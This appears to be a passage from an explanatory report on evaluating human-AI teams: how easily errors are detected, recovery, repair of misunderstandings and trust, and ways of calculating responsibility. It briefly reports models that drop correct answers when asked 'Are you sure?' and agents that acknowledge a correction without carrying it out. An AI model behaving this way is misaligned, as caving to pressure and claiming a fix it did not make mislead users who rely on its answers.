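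The study is less precise than its number of participants suggests. There were only ten patients, so the results for the most misleading predictions must depend on very few cases, and other cases might have produced a larger or smaller drop. Nearly all the participants were students, although the analysis accounted for their clinical experience. They gave one rating per case, so the test couldn't measure how long a nurse would take to realise the mistake as the patient got worse.

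### Why the researchers don't average the results

Morey, Rayo and Woods refuse to combine good and bad AI performance in one score. An average depends on how often the AI misleads people in the test, and the tester chooses that frequency. If every prediction were either very accurate or very misleading, with effects at the midpoints of the two ranges (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%), the average could fall anywhere between those two figures, depending on the mix the tester chose.

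| Misleading predictions | Average change in performance |
|---|---|
| 10% | +43% |
| 20% | +26% |
| 36% | About 0 |
| 50% | −24% |

The behavior of the people and the AI is the same in every row. If 20% of predictions are misleading, a hospital would see a good average improvement and might never learn that its nurses can't tell who is in danger in those cases. Averaging also lets a small gain for a stable patient offset a missed emergency. And if the hospital's patients change so that the AI is wrong more often, the old average no longer applies, though the separate results still might.

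Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) reports the researchers' two proposed minimum requirements, which are to test people and AI together and to do so across the full range from strong to weak AI performance. This is good advice for reporting a test, but it doesn't settle whether to use the AI. A hospital still has to weigh the gains against the losses by estimating how often each occurs and how much good or harm it does. Separate results for strong and weak AI performance let each hospital make that calculation with its own figures.

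### Error detectability

Error detectability is how easily the people in a team can notice an AI error and correct it. It belongs to the combination of an AI, its users and their working conditions, so a test of the AI alone can't measure it. The number of errors that do damage depends on both members:

Errors that reach the outcome = AI errors × (1 − share that people catch and correct)

If an agent makes 20 errors a month and its users correct 95% of them, 1 remains in the finished work. If a more accurate agent makes 5 errors a month and its users correct 40%, 3 remain. The less accurate agent gives the better result, though the formula doesn't count the time users spend on the 19 corrections.

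An error is easier to catch if it looks wrong. In the drone experiments, anyone looking at a blank display could see the fault, but a pilot that asked a reasonable question for the third time could seem like a slow colleague. Evidence that doesn't come from the AI also helps, but making it available is not enough. The nurses had such evidence and still missed the errors.

Errors can be even harder to notice when several agents share the work. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) note in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review of research on such risks, that one agent's output often becomes another's input, and that errors spread this way are difficult to detect and trace. Suppose one agent misreads the date on an invoice, a second assigns the invoice to the wrong tax year, and a third summarizes that year. The summary matches the tax records, but both are wrong. A bookkeeper who checks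 only the last step will find nothing, and if she does spot the wrong total, she may blame the agent that added it up. Testers can plant the same error at different steps and compare how often people catch it and correctly identify its source.

Developers can try to make errors more visible. The first principle on the Ohio State group's preliminary list is that a machine should show how its model of a situation differs from reality, even when it cannot detect the difference itself. A simple display can do part of this. If a prediction is shown with the time of the last blood test it used, a nurse can see that it doesn't include the one from ten minutes ago. Nurses might not act on that information, however. In the experiment with planted errors in AI plans, reviewers given questions designed to make them think harder did not reliably find more errors than reviewers without such questions.

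### Why recovery is hard to measure

Real failures are too rare to provide much data. If an agent fails badly once in 500 cases and a team handles 100 cases a week, the team will see about ten bad failures a year. If it catches 8 of the 10, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. By the time the team has seen enough failures for a better estimate, the agent will probably have changed. The National Academies committee adds that unusual failures often come from subtle interactions that nobody foresaw. The committee found little guidance on how to test teams at the limits of what their AI can do.

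Testers who inject failures can plant as many as they need and give every team the same ones. But people who expect failures look for them. The drone crews faced at least two in every mission after the first, and Demir and colleagues suspect that the crews quickly got used to this. Long and irregular gaps between failures make a test more realistic, but each result then takes more hours.

Planted failures also have to resemble real ones. The drone pilot's script imitated software with very limited English, and its repeated requests were noticeably odd. Current AI agents write fluently, and their errors can look like competent work. The crews' success rates therefore don't apply to today's systems, although the method does. A firm can plant errors that its own agent has made, as long as it keeps a list of what it planted and, before the work goes out, removes any errors the team missed.

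A team that prevents failures has fewer chances to show that it can recover from them. For example, two teams might each face 20 potential failures in a year. The first prevents 18 by keeping its agent's customer records up to date, and recovers from 1 of the remaining 2. The second prevents none and recovers from 16.

| | Careful team | Reactive team |
|---|---|---|
| Potential failures | 20 | 20 |
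| Prevented | 18 | 0 |
| Recovered from | 1 of 2 | 16 of 20 |
| Recovery rate | 50% | 80% |
| Failures that reach the outcome | 1 | 4 |

The reactive team has the higher recovery rate but also four times as many failures in its finished work. The comparison is also unfair to the careful team because the two failures that got past its precautions were probably the hardest ones. Planting the same failures in both teams' work, after the precautions have had their effect, would show which team recovers better but not which is safer, because safety also depends on the 18 failures that the careful team prevented.

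## How are misunderstandings and damaged trust repaired?

Repair is the steps partners take to notice and fix a misunderstanding or to restore damaged trust. It may still be needed after the errors from a failure are corrected. For example, a bookkeeper can correct every wrong entry and still have an agent that misunderstands her requests or that she no longer wants to use. Researchers measure the repair of misunderstandings mostly from transcripts, and the repair of trust from questionnaires and behaviour.

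### Counting repairs in a transcript

Grounding is how partners in a conversation check that they understand each other. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan gave an influential account of it in 1991. People ground by saying "OK", repeating a request or asking what the other person meant, and they repair the misunderstandings they find.

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) explains the terms conversation analysts use to describe repair. A repair has a trouble source (whatever caused the problem), an initiation (someone signals the problem) and a completion (someone solves it). Either partner can initiate or complete a repair, though people generally prefer to fix their own trouble.

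Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to draft a payment reminder to Hill. The firm has two customers with that name, so her message is the trouble source. The agent drafts a reminder to Hill Ltd, she asks it to add the bank details, and it does. In the fifth message, she initiates a repair by writing that she meant Hill & Sons. The agent replies that it understands and changes the name, but leaves in the amount Hill Ltd owes. She points this out, and the agent corrects the amount in the eighth message.

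| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Who initiated the repairs | The bookkeeper, both times |
| Messages between the trouble source and the first repair | 3 |
| Messages from the first repair to a correct draft | 4 |
| Clarifying questions from the agent | 0 in 4 messages |
| Corrections that the agent carried out fully in its next message | 1 of 2 |

If the agent had begun by asking which Hill she meant, the draft could have been right by the fourth message. But a low number of repairs is not always a good sign, since the transcript would also contain none if she had never noticed the wrong name.

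The last count matters because an AI can acknowledge a correction without acting on it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) measures the gap between the two. For the Gemini 2.5 models it reports, the gap was small overall but clearest in coding, where an early assumption shapes the structure of the whole program.

### Grounding in real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) counted how often users corrected a misunderstanding or reworded an earlier request. They studied logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and conversations where a person played the assistant. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a small sample by hand. These corrections and rewordings made up about 23% of users' messages to AI assistants and about 7% of those to human assistants.

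In the paper, AI assistants and human assistants each asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their messages. The paper also reports that people were three times as likely as AI assistants to do this, but those people were the AI assistants' own users (6% of messages). The two groups of assistants differed more clearly in how often they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, which happened in 45% of the AI assistants' messages and 5% of the human assistants'. The human assistants handled different kinds of request, which may explain part of this difference.

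In the ChatGPT logs, users were more likely to correct or reword a request if they had just done so. The chance that a user's message was a correction or rewording was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% if their previous message had been one. This may be because failed repairs cause further failures, or because some requests are hard from start to finish.

Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real opening requests. For each one, the AI should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or do neither. Choosing at random would score 33%, but seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was.

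These scores depend on a debatable standard for which requests need clarification. The researchers predicted how the user would continue after each request and kept the requests where the prediction had come true. A request may therefore count as needing clarification because a user of an older chatbot had trouble with it, even though a better chatbot might have answered it well immediately.

### Recovering from an early wrong assumption

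Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when an AI gets its instructions gradually. They split each of 600 benchmark instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user asks how long he will take to get ready, then reveals at most one further fact per message. A model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting must then correct its answer to five.

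Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when instructions were split across several messages than when they were given complete in one. GPT-4.1's score for writing database queries fell from 93% to 46%. When the models got all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions explains little of the loss.

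The researchers ran each conversation ten times and separated two kinds of decline:

Aptitude = score in the 90th-percentile run

Unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability. Good and bad runs of the same instruction were 50 points apart on average. The models could often still do the task, but they tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on their wrong answers.

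Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 77% on four of the tasks. Giving it the same facts in one message at the start of a new conversation resulted in an average of 91%. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one than to keep making corrections.

The simulated user never objects to a wrong answer and only supplies the next fact, so the test measures how well an AI recovers without help. A real person might notice the wrong assumption and correct it. But real people also forget to mention facts, whereas the simulated user could always supply everything the AI needed. For this reason, Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem.

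### What newer models do

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, including some much newer ones.

| Model | Points lost with split instructions (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The newer OpenAI model's score dropped less than GPT-4o's, though still considerably. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the fewest points when the instructions were split, so a single-message benchmark would not have shown which model's performance drops least in conversation. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because Li and colleagues scored only the final answer, while Laban and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the AI gave a correct answer.

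Li and colleagues also replayed the conversations after replacing the AI's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but made 195 of 1,329 successes fail. Some answers would have changed on any rerun, but in a smaller test with one model, removing the replies helped more than rerunning the conversation unchanged. Earlier replies can therefore cause later failures, although deleting them all is a poor remedy. Doing so generally made coding worse, perhaps because the AI lost useful drafts.

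Newer models also differ in how well they track revised facts. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated price after several revisions, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more consistent.

Training can remove much of the performance loss that occurs when information arrives in pieces, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to wait or ask when information was missing, then to answer as they would have if they had received everything at once. This removed 75% to 100% of the loss on arithmetic problems.

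### When the user questions an answer

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested repairs that the user starts. They gave five models about 5,100 arithmetic problems, roughly half of them unsolvable, and then questioned every answer, right or wrong. The mildest challenge was "Are you sure?" Two of the models reacted in opposite ways on the solvable problems.

| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 97% | 95% |
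| Right answers kept after "Are you sure?" | 99% | 57% |
| Wrong answers corrected | About 5–10% | About 62–70% |
| Right after the question (calculated from the rows above) | About 97% | About 57% |

The DeepSeek model, a version of R1, corrected most of its mistakes but abandoned so many right answers that questioning it did far more harm than good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its right answers and corrected 12% to 24% of its wrong ones, which was closer to GPT-4o's results. A test of repair must therefore challenge right answers as well as wrong ones.

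Asking an AI "Are you sure?" doesn't tell it what is wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews earlier research that found language models have trouble correcting themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when told where it is. A person who can point to the error may therefore help the team a lot, even if she couldn't solve the problem herself.

### Measuring the repair of trust

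Researchers can measure trust before an error, just after it, and again after an apology, an explanation, a promise or a run of good work. The share of the lost trust that has returned is

Trust regained = (trust after repair − trust after error) / (trust before error − trust after error)

Suppose a group of bookkeepers rate their trust in an agent at 6 out of 7 before an error, 3 after it and 4.5 after an apology. They have regained 1.5 of the 3 points they lost, or 50%. If a similar group that got no apology has returned to 4.2 by then, 40% of the lost trust would have come back without the apology, so the apology added only 10 percentage points.

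Trust and reliance can change separately, so a study should measure both at each point. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) did this by having participants decide whether each of an AI's answers was right and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. Participants then learned whether the answer was right, so the researchers could track trust from one answer to the next over about 18,000 interactions.

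### Which repairs work

Much of the evidence comes from studies of robots. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was very small. Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

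Promising to do better can be riskier than giving a general apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites a study in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. But in the online experiment in *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that gave a general apology. A study that measures trust only right after the promise would miss this loss.

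Trust is harder to repair after repeated errors. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. This doesn't show that the damage was permanent, because in such experiments the next error may come before trust has had time to recover (*When Robots Say No*, 2025).

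These results may not carry over to AI teammates without a body. In *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, Harris (2023) tried to test apologies and denials in live teams where a person secretly played the AI, but had too few participants to reach a conclusion.

### Do errors on easy tasks cost more?

Generative AI sometimes fails at things people find easy while succeeding at things they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard tasks. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

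Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The best strategy was therefore to bid what the chance was worth to them. The last column below shows the average reward a participant could expect if the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen.

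| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, but the bids fell by 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. The small drop in bids may be partly reasonable, since ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write the new prompts themselves.

Errors on easy diagrams did not clearly lower bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI may be an exception. In this group, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

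The questionnaire results differed from the bids. Errors on easy diagrams did more damage to people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them, so researchers using only questionnaires would have concluded that these errors matter more. The experiment can't show how reliance returns, because the tool never apologised and participants saw no results from their own prompts until the end.

### When restored trust is the wrong goal

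If an AI is still unreliable after an error, people should rely on it less. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent makes a bad mistake and apologises. Checking an entry takes $1 of her time and catches any error, while an error she misses costs $20, so checking everything is worthwhile if more than 5% of the entries are wrong. The table gives the total cost for 100 entries.

| | Agent fixed (1% wrong) | Agent not fixed (10% wrong) |
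|---|---|---|
| The apology restores her trust and she checks 10 entries | $28 | $190 |
| Her trust stays low and she checks all 100 | $100 | $100 |

Restoring the user's trust in the agent saves $72 if someone has fixed the agent and costs $90 if nobody has. A measure that rewards restored trust would score the apology well in both cases. A better measure would compare her reliance with the agent's current error rate, and score her higher for checking more when the agent is still unreliable.

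An apology is weak evidence that anything has changed. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examined AI agents that could apologise to and compensate each other after failing to cooperate. Sometimes both agents went on to cooperate and sometimes neither did, depending heavily on the model. The paper therefore recommends judging repair by what agents do next.

An explanation can help more if it describes the AI's limits. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* recommends this, but warns that explanations can also create misplaced confidence. If the bookkeeper learns that her agent confuses customers with similar names, she can check those entries and approve most of the others. To see whether the explanation worked, a researcher would measure her reliance on the agent separately for the two kinds of entry. It should fall for similar names and recover for the rest,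 even if her overall trust score doesn't change.

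## Calculating who caused an outcome

To prevent another failure, a team has to know whose actions caused the previous one. The last person to act is the easiest to identify, but may not have caused it. Suppose a bookkeeper signs a wrong tax return because her AI agent misread an invoice and nothing in the draft showed the error. She acted last, but a more careful bookkeeper would have signed the same return. The mistake would not have happened if the agent had read the invoice correctly.

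Causal responsibility depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened if a team member had acted differently. The simplest test is to change one member's action and see whether the outcome changes. This test fails when two members each make an error that would have caused the harm alone. Correcting only one error would not prevent the harm, so by this test neither member caused it.

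### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate the problem with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote was, yet the votes still caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern count how many other things would have to change first:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this member's action becomes decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning voter's degree is 1. Anyone whose action was not a cause at all gets 0.

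Suppose an AI agent and the bookkeeper who checks its work both make an error. If the agent drafts a payment to the wrong supplier and the bookkeeper approves it, the payment goes out only because both erred. Either member could have prevented the harm alone, so each has a degree of 1. Suppose instead that the agent uses the wrong tax rate and the bookkeeper leaves out an invoice, and either mistake alone would bring the same fine. One error would have to be removed before the other became decisive, so k is 1 and each member has a degree of 1/2.

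A degree of 1 means that a member could have prevented the harm alone. This may be true of more than one member, so these degrees are not shares and need not add up to 1. In the payment example, they add up to 2.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value divides the outcome into shares. It comes from economics, where its original purpose was to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had earned it together, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021).

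To apply it to harm, start with everyone doing their job properly, then add the members' errors one at a time. Record whose error tips the outcome into harm, and repeat this for every possible order. A member's share is the average of their contributions:

Shapley share = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(S and this member) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of members, and the sum runs over all n! possible orders. S is the set of members who come earlier in a given order, and v is 1 if their errors cause harm and 0 if they don't.

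| | Harm needs both errors | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error first, then the checker's | Checker's error tips the outcome | AI's error tips the outcome |
| Checker's error first, then the AI's | AI's error tips the outcome | Checker's error tips the outcome |
| Shapley share of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1 | 1/2 |

Shapley shares always add up to the whole harm, which helps if someone has to divide a cost. A $1,000 fine would split into $500 each. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes three requirements for dividing a group's blame, and only the Shapley value meets all of them. The shares should add up to the total, they should not depend on how the members are named, and a member who contributes more to the group's blame should get a larger share.

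The Shapley shares are the same in both versions of the example, but the two versions call for different remedies. If the harm occurs only when both members err, making one member more reliable is enough to prevent it. If either error alone causes the harm, both members have to become more reliable. The degree of responsibility does differ between the two versions.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the degree for using only the smallest group that could have changed the outcome and ignoring how many such groups a member belongs to. Suppose a firm can claim a refund only if its manager signs a form that either the bookkeeper or the AI agent has filled in. Nobody does anything, and the firm loses the refund. Claiming it would have taken the manager and one other member, so all three have a degree of 1/2. The manager's Shapley share, however, is 2/3,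 and the other two get 1/6 each, because either of them could have replaced the other but nobody could have replaced the manager.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that the Shapley value assigns more blame to members who contribute more, which may clash with people's sense of fairness in joint work. This is a good reason not to use a Shapley share to judge someone's conduct, but it doesn't make the share a worse description of what caused the harm.

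### What a member could have known

Neither calculation accounts for what the members knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate measure, the degree of blame, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear for the outcome. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

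The same calculation applies to a bookkeeper who approves a draft without opening it. If 5% of the agent's drafts contain a harmful error, and her degree of responsibility for approving such a draft is 1, her degree of blame is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the agent had marked the draft as uncertain, and half of the drafts it marks this way contain such an error, her degree of blame rises to 0.5. The calculation can use what she should have known instead of what she knew, which matters if she ignored the warning. It leaves out her intentions and the alternatives she had, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgement.

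### How much of the decision was the person's own

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley shares, as used here, explain one event after it has happened. Someone designing a system wants to know how much a person will contribute on average over many future cases. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, answer this with entropy, the measure of variety used in the drone studies. Here it measures uncertainty about what the person will do:

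Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the person's final action and Y is the machine's output. H(X) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who hasn't seen the machine's output, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they have. The ratio H(X | Y) / H(X) is 0 if the output fully determines the person's action and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose an agent recommends paying 50 invoices and holding another 50, and the bookkeeper makes the final decision on each. The table shows her responsibility if she overrules equal numbers of "pay" and "hold" recommendations.

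| Overruled in each group of 50 | Recommendations she follows | Her responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 14% |
| 5 | 90% | 47% |
| 25 | 50% | 100% |

A bookkeeper who approves nearly everything the agent proposes therefore has little causal responsibility, even though she formally makes every decision. The figure is 14% rather than 2% because the formula divides up uncertainty, not decisions.

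The formula does not show whether her decisions were good, since she could score 100% by tossing a coin for every invoice. Like a rate of agreement, it also can't distinguish a careless bookkeeper from one who works out every answer herself and agrees with the agent each time, because both score 0%.

A firm also can't calculate her responsibility from an approval rate. Suppose the agent recommends paying all 100 invoices and she approves 98. If its recommendation is the only output recorded, her calculated responsibility is 100%, because a recommendation that never varies can't predict which two invoices she will reject. Douer and Meyer's general formula avoids this problem by including the information behind the recommendation, but few logs would contain all of it.

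Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon whose operator can always override it. In their main example, once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility fell below 20%. They conclude that a rule requiring a person in the loop does not ensure that the person has much influence. The model assumes that the person's and machine's abilities stay constant, and it leaves out time pressure. Its results are averages, so they can't be used to determine who caused a particular accident. A later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), addresses that question.

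### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

The weapon calculations assume an ideally rational operator. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared real people with this ideal. In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer than sound ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed how a classification system had judged the same item.

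The researchers made the task harder for some participants than for others. They gave everyone both a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. They calculated the responsibility an ideal person would have, then applied the same formula to what the participants did. Participants also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 30 students who all had the hard task, repeated one condition and added a strong system that was quick to raise alarms.

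| Person | System | Calculated | Measured | Felt (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Weak | Strong (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak | Strong, quick to raise alarms (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The model predicted the order of the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.98 between calculated and measured responsibility across the six rows. But a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far off, and weak participants with a strong system took on almost four times the responsibility the model predicted. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the system too often. They would have been more accurate if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light every time, so more human responsibility does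 not always improve the result.

Felt responsibility rose and fell with measured responsibility (correlation 0.94). Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution quite accurately, though a rating of 2.5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with a measured responsibility of 46%. The ratings depended more on how good people thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. Participants also learned after every item whether they had been right, which would have made their contribution easier to judge than it is in most jobs.

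The ratings came mostly from questions about how much participants had used the system, so "felt responsibility" here means felt contribution rather than guilt. How people assign blame is a separate matter, although the review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's judgements about group members better than simply testing whether changing one action would have changed the outcome.

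### Tracing contributions through a long job

The invented examples involve one action per member, but a real project may involve hundreds. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), a measure for such cases. They built it for teams of 3 to 20 AI agents, with no human members, doing jobs in an online role-playing game.

A language model first identifies the action that achieved the goal, such as crafting a magic staff. It then works backwards through the rounds of the game, marking each earlier action that helped make an already marked action possible. In the staff example, a lumberjack's delivery of logs counts because another agent needed them to make sticks for the staff. The score is

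CCE = actions that contributed to success / all actions

In that example, 12 of the team's 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44%. Calculating the score separately for each agent shows whose work was wasted.

Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four main models tested, averaged 0.32. Every failed job scores 0, and Gemini 3 Flash failed 48% of its jobs. On the jobs it completed, it scored 0.61. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded less often but scored slightly higher when it did, at 0.65. The average therefore mixes how often a team fails with how much effort it wastes, whereas Shu and colleagues take the 0.32 to mean that less than a third of Gemini 3 Flash's actions contributed to success.

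The underlying judgements seem fairly reliable. A person who independently labelled 84 actions agreed with the language model on 82% of them. A larger problem for human-AI teams is that CCE covers only actions that someone took, so it would miss a bookkeeper's failure to check a draft. CCE also can't show who caused a failure, because failed jobs automatically score 0.

### Finding the step that went wrong

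In automated failure attribution, a program reads the record of a failed job and identifies the agent and the step responsible. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of AI agents had to count the films that appeared on two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another made the decisive error at step 16 by overlooking a film in the table, and the wrong total appeared at step 19.

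Deng and colleagues use a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The method then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they went, and chooses the decisive step. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) also turn the record into a map, which a second AI agent explores while checking it against the original log. The table gives each method's best results on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed jobs, and on its larger successor, Who&When Pro.

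| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all jobs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-crafted teams | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, sample of text jobs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Finding the agent is easier than finding the step because one agent may act many times, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes. Progress has been fast since Who&When came out in 2025, when its creators reported finding the right step in 25.5% of jobs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives those figures and warns that a program can score well by learning where in a record the decisive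 step usually falls. It recommends reporting how far a method beats a guess based on position alone.

The 80.3% is high partly because the test is easier. When the same language model was shown the whole record and asked for the decisive step, it succeeded in 17.9% of Who&When jobs and 69.7% of the Pro sample. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by planting an error in a job that had originally succeeded. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset includes only cases where the planted error turned success into failure. This is good evidence that the error mattered, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the original jobs contained no other fatal error.

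Deng and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the job succeed. This definition has the same problem as in the tax example when either of two errors alone would cause failure. If the agent's wrong tax rate and the bookkeeper's missing invoice would each have brought the fine, correcting only one would not have prevented it, so no step fits the definition.

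Researchers can test a diagnosis by running the job again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a chosen step, measures how the chance of failure changes, and uses Shapley values when several steps interact. A successful rerun doesn't prove that the diagnosis found the original cause because, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) acknowledges, a change that rescues a job may not correct the earliest error. Replay is also much harder with people, since a bookkeeper, unlike an AI agent, can't start again from step 15 with no memory of what followed.

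### Whether failing to check counts as an action

All these calculations depend on assumptions about how actions lead to the outcome. The degree of responsibility and the Shapley shares use an explicit causal model, and its details can change the result. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Both children count as causes if the model includes only who threw, but only Suzy does if it also includes whose rock hit the bottle.

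The methods also need good records of what each member did and what information they had. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that complete records, including what each agent received, improved failure attribution by up to 76.5% compared with partial ones. A human-AI team's log will usually be partial. For example, it may show that the bookkeeper opened a draft but not what she looked at.

Whoever builds the model also has to decide whether a failure to check counts as an action. Suppose an agent makes an error and the bookkeeper never opens the draft. If the model includes only the agent's action, the agent's Shapley share is 1. If it also includes the bookkeeper's missed check, each gets 1/2, and adding a manager who could also have checked reduces each share to 1/3. A firm could keep lowering the agent's share by adding more people who could have checked.

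One way to limit the list of causes is to consider what is normal, as the refined definition in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) does. The bookkeeper's missed check then counts more readily as a cause if she routinely checks drafts, and a colleague who never deals with tax would probably not count at all.

Published methods differ in how they determine who caused an outcome. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, an operator who lets an attack go ahead by doing nothing has made a choice, just like one who presses a button. Definitions of the decisive step also differ. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice on Monday and the bookkeeper files the return on Friday without checking it. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, the decisive step is the agent's mistake on Monday. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead defines the failure step as the first point at which failure is inevitable.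 If the return can't be changed after filing, the failure step is the filing on Friday, and the bookkeeper is responsible.

In some systems, the person sees only some of the cases, as when an agent books the payments it is sure about and passes only the doubtful ones to the bookkeeper. Under the rules that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin propose, the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on are responsible if the agent books a payment wrongly without consulting her. This holds even if the bookkeeper would have made the same mistake, because the researchers expect an AI to consider asking for human help. Asking her would not have changed the outcome in that case, so their proposal enforces a standard of conduct rather than measuring what anyone caused.

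## How people assign responsibility and act on it

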